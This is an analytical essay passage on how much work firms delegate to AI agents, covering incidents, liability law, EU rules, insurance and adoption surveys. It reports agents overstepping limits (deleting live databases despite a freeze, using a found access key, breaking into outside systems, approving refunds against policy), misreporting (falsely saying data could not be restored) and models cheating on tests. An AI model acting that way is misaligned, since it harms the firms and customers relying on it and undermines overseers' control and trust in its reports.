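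- In Ohio, the state's Supreme Court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in a case involving four invented citations. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that she had also made false statements to a judge and owed over $647,000 in judgments, so the penalty was not for the AI errors alone.

The Ohio court also criticised her use of seven real cases, which either lacked the quotations she attributed to them or did not support her argument. A program that only checks that a case exists would catch the invented cases but not these errors. If lawyers rely on such programs, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably be misused real cases, which are harder to detect.

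Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline refused the refund. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* reports that the airline, in effect, treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline could have avoided the dispute by having the chatbot show customers the text of its fare rules. The sum was small because only one customer complained. If 1,000 customers had received the same answer and each had lost as much, the bill would have exceeded C$800,000.

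A repeated error also caused the damage at a drinks manufacturer. Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news site relaying a CNBC report, describes an AI system that did not recognise the company's new holiday labels, treated them as a fault and kept ordering more production. The company ended up with several hundred thousand surplus cans. A limit on total production would have stopped the excess orders, even if nobody had foreseen a problem with labels.

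According to the same report, IBM discovered a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds against company policy after such refunds brought good reviews. This case falls between a mistake and overreach, because the agent was allowed to grant refunds, but not these. Știrile ProTV's account doesn't name the company or give the amount it lost, so the story is better evidence of how such a failure can happen than of what it costs. A separate program that checked each refund against the policy would have blocked the ones that broke it, regardless of the agent's goal.

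The payment company Klarna relied heavily on AI for customer service, but its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded in May 2025 that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Customers first received worse service, and Klarna then paid to bring in more people. Comparing a sample of the AI's conversations with those of human staff before expanding its use could have revealed the problem earlier. The reversal was only partial. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was "very much still AI-first" and was not replacing most employees who left.

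### Actions beyond the task

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose software lets people build programs by describing them. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then generated a false message that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. He mainly lost time, and NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive promised him a refund. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically, which would have prevented the deletion because, unlike the freeze, it did not depend on the agent following an instruction.

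The consequences were worse at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work when some login details failed. According to The Indian Express's *'No warning, no confirmation'*, the agent found an access key stored elsewhere and used it to send a deletion command to the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that this command erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Some rental firms could no longer find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

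The Indian Express reports that PocketOS restored a partial backup with significant gaps, while Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Both accounts may be accurate but describe different days. Either way, the rental firms and their customers bore part of the loss, although they had not chosen to use the agent.

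It would have helped if the key had lacked permission to delete anything, if the provider had asked for confirmation, or if PocketOS had kept its backups where the same key didn't work. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the industry's weak safeguards and said that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing". He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, since his own company had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. But he is right about instructions, as Lemkin's failed freeze also shows.

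The written confessions that both agents produced, which the headlines quoted, are poor evidence of what went wrong. A language model generates an explanation of its behaviour in the same way as any other text, and the Replit agent's statement about recovering the data was wrong. An investigator should rely on the record of commands instead.

Such incidents have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026, and that backups saved only some of the data. In October, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described a similar loss at a television production, where an agent had access to the server holding the finished season.

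In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing or training reached other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI is fighting a lawsuit over such incidents. According to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, OpenAI points out in its defence that it held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

### Why better accuracy does not remove the risk

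Accuracy tests usually record whether the agent finished the job. If the PocketOS agent had fixed the login problem with the key it found, such a test would have counted that as a success, even though nobody had authorised the agent to use the key. METR found that some models cheated on its tasks, which raises the same problem.

More capable agents can also be more likely to overreach. When the login failed, a weaker agent might have stopped, but a stronger one can search for another key, work out what it opens and write a valid command. This would matter less if models learned to respect limits as quickly as they learn to get around obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models in their study broke far fewer rules, so improvement is possible. However, a firm has to measure that improvement separately from accuracy.

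The number of tasks matters too. If an agent does something seriously harmful outside its job once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that delegates 100 tasks a month can expect this about once in eight years. If the firm starts delegating 5,000 tasks a month because a new model is more accurate, it can expect one incident every two months, unless the new model also causes such harm less often.

The possible loss is also much larger. If the agent matches a €300 invoice wrongly, the firm will usually lose no more than about €300. If the agent deletes the ledger while trying to match the same invoice, the loss depends on what it has permission to access. A firm that delegates only low-value tasks can therefore still suffer a large loss.

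### What incidents can and cannot prove

These cases show that certain failures happen and which precautions were missing, but not how often agents fail. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. That would be one case in about 5,300 tasks if the agents did a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they did a billion. Nobody knows how many tasks they did, and routine successes don't make the news. Cyera also sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if customers find the count of cases alarming.

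The surveys are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports the share of firms that have had an incident, which can be high even if agents rarely fail on any one task. If an agent misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a firm that has delegated 7,000 tasks has a 50% chance of having seen at least one incident. "Gone rogue" could also mean anything from an unwanted email to a deleted database. A firm therefore can't use the headline figure to decide how far to delegate.

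Failures that are easy to see are also more likely to be reported. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but the invented books in Deloitte's report went unnoticed until an outside expert read it. He could read it only because the department had published it, and the same errors in an internal report might never have come to light. Noe Ramos, an executive at the contract-software company Agiloft, warns in the CNBC report relayed by Știrile ProTV that autonomous systems often fail unnoticed and on a large scale. If she is right, the published cases understate how common unnoticed errors are, even if they exaggerate the danger of dramatic failures.

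### Who answers in law

An organisation that uses an AI system is usually responsible to its own customers for what the system does. The Air Canada ruling is the best-known example, although it came from a small-claims tribunal and binds only the parties. The law firm Dickinson Wright expects US courts to reach the same result. An influential summary of American agency law classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. A firm therefore can't escape liability by arguing that the program acted entirely on its own account, as it sometimes can with an employee.

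Contracts made by software can also bind a firm. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which an "electronic agent" can conclude a contract that no person has reviewed. If the accounts department's agent orders 10,000 boxes of paper instead of ten, the firm may well have to negotiate with the supplier as if it had simply changed its mind.

It is much less clear how the firm can pass the loss on. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes liability for agents' harm to consumers as still wide open. At PocketOS, for example, one company developed the model, another built the agent, a third ran the cloud service and PocketOS connected them. The rental firms would turn to PocketOS first, because it sold them the software. Whether PocketOS could recover anything from the other three would depend largely on its contracts with them. Dickinson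 Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such terms may not protect vendors completely. A federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells AI hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies. Neither ruling established that the vendor was liable.

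When an AI agent harms strangers, intent can also be a problem. American computer-crime laws generally apply to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and a company may not have known what its agent was doing. Victims can argue instead that the company was careless. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026 would make the developers of agents and the businesses that run them liable, in some cases criminally, when agents break into systems.

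On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' unauthorised access to outside systems, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has ruled on the claims. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told the state it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that OpenAI had made an extensive effort to address it.

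The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company far more.

### Duties to check and to keep a person involved

Some professionals must verify their work no matter who or what produced it. The judge in the New York trademark case punished the lawyer for repeatedly refusing to check the AI's results, and wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research and writing. John Ferrell, who chairs the grievance committee of the Ohio State Bar Association, told WVXU that existing rules cover most such cases, since citing a fake case is a violation with or without AI. For this kind of work, the law in effect rules out unchecked delegation, however low the error rate becomes.

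Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a loan typically does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

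A firm can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". European data-protection authorities require meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.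 The organisations must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Neither article specifies what share of errors the overseer must catch. An organisation could therefore appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and still not know whether she finds half the errors or a tenth. Matching supplier invoices normally falls outside both Article 22 and the high-risk rules, so the accounts department has to set its own standard.

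### What insurers will pay for

Firms can't assume that their insurance covers an AI system's mistakes. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer adopts them, the firm bears those losses.

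Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy that pays for certain losses if an AI system performs worse than expected after an initial assessment. It covers a decline in performance, but not necessarily the errors already expected at the assessment, and the firm needs a measured error rate to show the decline. A manager who counts on insurance to limit the loss per error should therefore read the exclusions before deciding how much of the AI's work to check.

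### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic argues that requiring human approval for everything an agent does would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Ramos also recommends that people stop checking every output and watch for trends and anomalies instead. The experiment in which most of Claude Code's testers approved a dangerous command supports both views. An agent can also break an approval rule, as Replit's did when it deleted the database after Lemkin had told it not to proceed without his approval.

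The objection applies much less to requiring approval for a few irreversible actions. PocketOS would rarely need to delete its live database, so a confirmation request from the cloud provider would have been unusual enough to attract attention. Watching for trends could have stopped the drinks manufacturer's surplus early, but not a deletion that took nine seconds. The European rules require someone who can understand, override and stop the system, but they don't require approval of every action either.

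## Do organisations delegate too little out of habit?

A firm may require its bookkeeper to approve every ledger entry its AI agent writes, even though no law requires this. Her manager may have measured the agent's errors and worked out that approval is worth the effort. Or he may have made the rule when the firm bought its first agent and never reviewed it. An outsider would see the same policy in both cases, but only the second is habit, and it amounts to under-delegation if the agent has since become good enough to work alone.

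### What firms do now

The broadest figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, compiled from the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of American firms with employees that had recently used AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

The Bureau has changed its question twice in that time. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it has since asked about any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025 and about 30% to the new one by February 2026. By October the figure was 40.7%. The Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"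 to comply with an executive order. The first two results with that wording were 24.2% and 25.0% of all firms, so the new wording seems to have made little difference.

Some well-known claims that adoption has stalled are based on answers to the old question. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, an Economist article published in Mint, reported that use had fallen sharply at the largest businesses, based on results the Bureau released in November 2025. Use at those businesses has risen steadily under the new question.

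These figures count any use of AI, so a firm that drafts one email with a chatbot counts as much as one that lets AI agents work in its ledger. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed a longer questionnaire that the Bureau sent out last winter. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. Of the firms where AI had replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number. About 117,000 businesses replied, around 10% of those asked, and firms with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

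Large companies have gone further with agents than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on an annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Scaling meant that the organisation had moved past trials in at least one function. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026, and no single function had agents at scale in more than 12% of organisations.

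Among McKinsey's respondents, 37% credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports even less effect in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Firms could be seeing so little effect because they are too timid to let AI do much, or because checking and repairing its work uses up most of the time it saves, so profit figures can't settle whether they delegate too little out of habit.

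*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares July and August surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let agents change live software with automated tests but no human review, or are preparing to do so within a year.

| Respondents at organisations with autonomous agents | July 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
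| Allow some unreviewed changes or are building towards it | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among those with the final say on buying AI | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval | 20% | 42% |

In August 32% already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The other 24% were still preparing. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents, so even a random sample would have a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the sample was not random, and different people answered each month.

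If the drop is real, these limits are hard to call a habit, because habits don't change this much in a month. The limits may not reflect careful measurement either. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July could have alarmed managers whose own agents were working as before. Plumb notes that the data don't show the cause of the drop.

Respondents' own experience also gave them reason for caution. Among those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that at least one agent or feature had passed the tests in the past year and then failed in front of customers. An organisation with hundreds of releases is counted after a single failure, so the 61% isn't an error rate. But it shows that passing the tests was often not enough, which is a good argument for a second check if that check would have caught the failure.

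### Anthropic's evidence that agents could do more

Anthropic's claim of a "deployment overhang", the gap between what models can handle and what people let them do, rests mainly on records from Claude Code. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured the length of each turn, meaning how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

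The longest turns lengthened smoothly, although Anthropic released new models during those months. If the models' ability had been the only limit, the longest turns should have jumped with each release. Anthropic therefore argues that people could have let existing models work for longer than they did. It also reports that, among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

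The smoothness of the rise is some evidence of reluctance to delegate, but not strong evidence. Anthropic gives three likely reasons for the rise: regular users came to trust the agent, they gave it more ambitious work, and the product kept improving. Only the first concerns reluctance. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users doubled and many people returned from holiday projects to ordinary work, so the measure depends on who is using the agent and for what. The figures for Anthropic's staff can be explained at least as well by people stepping in less because the agent was failing less.

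Anthropic's longest turns had fallen back to 42 minutes, which it compares with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take people nearly five hours. It says the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's is in human time and comes from a test where mistakes have no consequences. An agent that works five times as fast as a person needs one hour for a five-hour task, which isn't far from 42 minutes. Most turns are probably short because people ask for small things.

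The study's more useful finding for managers is that experienced users delegate more but also interrupt more often. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

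If so, their first setting was more cautious than they wanted once they knew the agent, which supports habit, or at least inertia, as an explanation. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, and many newcomers may have left the setting alone. But some of the increase could come from people who distrusted the agent giving up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their mind. The additional interruptions may also reflect harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

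The agent also limits itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Whether or not all of these questions were necessary, part of the gap between what the agent can do and what it does comes from the developer's training rather than from customers' caution.

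Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If companies set their limits by weighing errors against losses, one might expect them to supervise harder work more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, which would mean that convenience partly sets the limits. However, complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible.

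All of these figures come from Anthropic, which earns more when people delegate more. Claude, not a person, judged whether tasks were complex, risky or successful. Almost half of the outside companies' actions were in software engineering, where tests make mistakes easier to find than in law or accounting. Anthropic warns that trust may grow more slowly in other fields.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, suggests that people already adjust how much they delegate based on what they know. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if she can state exactly which reconciliation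 rules a program must enforce.

The agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Part of this gap comes from differences in the work. When Anthropic compared people doing similar tasks with similar models, each step up its five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more for an expert than for a novice. Among novices, 15% of sessions ended with hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among users rated intermediate or higher. (Many other sessions succeeded without such evidence.) The people who delegated most per instruction also got the best results, and a firm that gave novices the same freedom might well get worse ones.

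### Do people distrust algorithms too much?

The idea that people cling to their own judgement long predates language models. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing experts' predictions, such as whether a patient would recover, with those of simple formulas based on recorded facts. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of the studies.

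Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The formulas kept their advantage even over experienced experts.

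This is good evidence that a professional's confidence in her own judgement is a poor reason to reject an automatic rule. It applies best to decisions like those studied, such as predicting from a customer's payment record whether he will pay late. The formulas always gave the same answer to the same facts, and they couldn't take harmful actions such as deleting a database. An agent that reconciles accounts over a hundred steps is a different kind of system, so whether it does better than a bookkeeper needs to be tested separately.

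People seem to forgive a colleague's errors more readily than a machine's. In the experiments reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, such as how well business-school applicants would do in their studies, and saw its errors. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

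An accounts department could make the same mistake, because everyone hears about it when the agent pays a supplier twice, while the bookkeeper quietly corrects her own slips. But the participants in the experiment had seen evidence that the model was better, and most firms have no such comparison. A manager who tightens the rules after the agent's first visible error may be overreacting, or may have learned that he had overrated the agent.

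A later study by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting staff approve or change an agent's work may therefore make delegation acceptable to them, even where they catch few errors. That could make approvals worthwhile when a firm introduces an agent, provided that nobody relies on them to catch errors.

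Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, gave people identical advice and said it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Most participants relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional forecasters relied on it less, and their accuracy suffered. If that holds in offices, firms may delegate too little when their most experienced staff set the limits on delegation and too much when newcomers do.

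Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the two lines of research in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 163 studies with over 82,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task didn't require attention to individual circumstances. Otherwise they preferred a person. Aversion therefore more plausibly explains a hospital's reluctance to delegate conversations with patients than a firm's reluctance to delegate invoice matching.

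People can also delegate badly even when they don't distrust the AI. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–AI Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people and an AI system classified images. The AI was better on average. When it passed the images it was unsure of to people, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the people were poor at the task. When the people decided which images to pass to the AI, there was no such gain. They sensibly tried to keep the images they felt sure of, but they misjudged which ones they could classify correctly.

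Suppose the agent gets 2% of all invoices wrong and the bookkeeper 3%. Of 400 invoices, she keeps the 200 she feels surest about and gives the agent the rest. If her confidence is a good guide and she gets only 1% of those wrong, the firm can expect two errors from her and four from the agent, compared with eight if the agent did everything. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy, the firm can expect six errors from her and four from the agent, which is worse than using the agent alone.

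She already trusts the agent but is unaware of her own errors, so encouraging her to trust it more would not solve the problem. The firm could show her how often she was right when she felt sure, or let the agent choose which invoices to escalate, provided that its confidence is a good guide to whether it is right.

### Other reasons to hold back

Many firms may be right that they have little to delegate. Independent Tribune, a newspaper in North Carolina, reports that about 63% of the state's businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months think it doesn't apply to what they do. A roofing company may have no use for AI in laying roofs, though it could perhaps use it for invoices. AI use also differs greatly between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of 39.7% in the information sector in early May,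 and around 14% in retail.

Where AI does apply, the next step in the process may limit the gain. In results published by the MIT Sloan School of Management in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. This could happen, for example, if writing code made up 36% of the work on a release. If programmers then wrote code 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. Even if writing code took no time at all, they would rise by only 56%.

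A software company held up by testing, review and deciding what to build has little reason to delegate more programming until it has dealt with those. It looks timid from outside because its agents could clearly write more code. An accounts department could face the same limit if it can't close the month's books until the bank sends its statement and the finance director signs them.

In an article for The Economist, Ethan Mollick argued that the main obstacle to delegating more work to AI is organisations' cautious procedures and their wish to fit AI into existing structures. Microsoft agrees that there is an enormous gap between what models can do and what companies use them for, but says the cause is missing infrastructure. An agent needs an identity, permissions, access to the company's data and a record of its actions, and someone has to build all of this. Microsoft has a reason to stress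 these things because it sells them, but the point is sound, since an agent can't match invoices to orders without access to the orders.

Redesigning the work takes time away from doing it. Microsoft gave its own product teams three weeks with coaches and few other duties to learn new ways of working, which a small accounts department would struggle to do mid-quarter. According to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*, the consultancy Accenture also found that changes in companies' processes lag behind their use of AI. McKinsey's "high performers" are the 6% or so of respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of operating profit and call its effect significant. They stand out partly because they redesign workflows around AI. The redesign may explain their profits, or they may be well-run companies that would have done well with any new tool.

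*More than plug and play* (2026) uses repeated surveys of the same British firms and finds that management practices also predict which of them adopt AI. Good managers may be quicker to question old habits, but they may also keep the tidy records and clear procedures that an agent needs to be useful. In that case, the slower firms are held back by a practical problem rather than by habit.

About 20% of McKinsey's respondents also said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Other firms worry about control. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said that their most advanced agents did only simple, rule-based tasks. Only 16% thought that their security systems could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were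 comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. A company that can't contain an agent has good reason to restrict its access to such data, however accurate the agent is.

Firms also have reason to wait because they are usually liable for their agent's mistakes and often can't pass the loss on to the vendor. Many haven't measured their agent's error rate, which may require grading hundreds of tasks. It is prudent for a firm to keep its checks until it knows the rate, but if it never starts measuring, it is acting more out of habit than caution.

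Surveys that ask managers why they restrict agents can't fully separate these causes, because few managers would say they do so out of habit. They can respectably cite "security" or "governance" whether or not anyone has examined the risk.

Firms seem to adopt AI about as fast as they plan to. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that last winter 18% of American firms used AI in a business function and 22% expected to be using it within six months. By July, about 22% were using it. The plans may have been too modest, but if habit had been holding firms back, adoption would probably have fallen short of them.

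### Signs of over-delegation

Some organisations delegate too much. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in the Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, described AI output that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 American desk workers they surveyed, 40% said a colleague, manager or subordinate had sent them such work in the past month. Recipients spent almost two hours on average dealing with each case.

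If the sender saves one hour and the recipient loses two, the company loses an hour, even though the sender may look more productive. This is an everyday case of the conflict of interest that Huang and colleagues described, in which a worker gains from skipping a check while others bear the loss. The survey has weaknesses. People had to guess which documents came from AI and estimate their own lost time. Nobody knows how much poor work they received before AI, and one of the two groups behind the study belongs to BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching. The 2025 models were also weaker than today's, though better models might just make empty work harder to recognise.

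PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 14% of small businesses surveyed said customers now pay them to fix AI-generated output. Some of those customers presumably relied on AI for work it couldn't do. Others may have planned from the start to have AI write a draft and pay a professional to finish it, which can be cheaper than paying for the whole job.

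Many firms have set no limits on how staff use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. About 74% of those using AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it. These owners are not typical of small businesses, and owners without the training may well have even fewer policies. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers sometimes use AI for their tasks even though their firm has not formally adopted it. Such a firm could report that it delegates nothing to AI while its staff send out unchecked AI work every day.

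Written limits can mislead in the same way. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's actions only as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the policy gives it. A bank where a person signs off every action might seem to delegate too little but actually delegate too much, because the reviewers don't check what they sign. The bank then pays for the reviewers and still bears the errors they fail to catch.

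A firm can delegate too little and too much at once. It may have the bookkeeper approve thousands of two-cent corrections while its sales staff send customers AI-written quotations that nobody has read. An average of how much the firm delegates would hide both problems.

### How to tell habit from prudence

None of these surveys recorded a firm's error rates together with its limits, so they can't show how many firms delegate too little out of habit. A single firm can find out more about itself, but it first has to establish what its limits are in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long people take to approve an action, how often they edit or reject it, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted by testers, with the system set to block the planted actions before they take effect.

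The clearest sign of habit is a limit on delegation that doesn't change when the measured error rate falls. In the invented accounts example from earlier, a check costs €20 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs €1,000. If the agent gets 4% of accounts wrong, unchecked delegation costs €42 per account and checked delegation about €34, so the firm should check. If a new model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, unchecked delegation costs €7 and checked delegation about €23.50. A firm that still checks all 400 accounts then spends about €6,600 a month more than it needs to. Before dropping the check, it would have to grade enough of the new model's work to be confident in the 0.5% figure.

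A firm can write rules that adjust how much it delegates as test results change. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and calculates the agent's success rate at each level. The agent's autonomy level is the highest complexity at which its success rate is above a threshold the user chooses. Suppose a firm requires 98%, and its agent succeeds on 99.5% of single-invoice tasks, 98.5% of whole supplier accounts and 91% of month-end closings. The agent may then handle supplier accounts without supervision, but not month-end closings, and the firm recalculates the limit when it has results for the next model.

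Complexity alone is a poor basis for a limit, because some simple tasks, such as changing a supplier's bank details, are dangerous. A prudent firm would set a threshold for each kind of task based on how much money an error would lose, so a single rule for every payment from €20 to €50,000 is another sign that nobody has calculated the losses. By this standard, the organisations in VentureBeat's survey that let only specific low-risk agents work without review seem to be acting more from prudence than from habit.

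A prudent firm should also be willing to tighten its limits. If the firm takes on foreign suppliers and the agent starts to make more mistakes, the bookkeeper should go back to checking. A firm that loosens its limits with every new model and never tightens them may be following fashion.

The other useful comparison is between AI work and human work of equal quality. The firm could mix the agent's reconciliations with those of a junior bookkeeper who makes about as many mistakes, remove the names and ask a manager how much checking each one needs. If he asks for similar checks on both sets until he learns which is the agent's, and then asks for more on that set, his rule may reflect algorithm aversion.

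Even if the agent and the junior have the same error rate, the manager may have good reason to treat them differently. The agent's mistakes may be harder to spot or affect every account at once, and it may do things outside its task that the junior would never think of. The manager should be able to name such a difference and estimate how much it matters. If his only reason is that a machine did the work, he is holding the agent to a standard he doesn't apply to people.

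A change of default is another way to test whether habit limits delegation, because it changes what people do by inertia without changing the agent's ability. Anthropic made auto mode, Claude Code's automated approval, the default for individuals and teams but not for large companies. Suppose most small teams now leave auto mode on and most large companies leave it off, although both use the same models for similar work. Some large companies will have studied the risks and decided against it. But if many can't show that they made such a decision, they are leaving it off because that is the default.

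A manager can apply the simplest version of this test to their own department by asking when someone last changed the approval rule and what error rate they had in mind. If the last change came before the current model and nobody had an error rate in mind, the rule might still be right, but only by luck.
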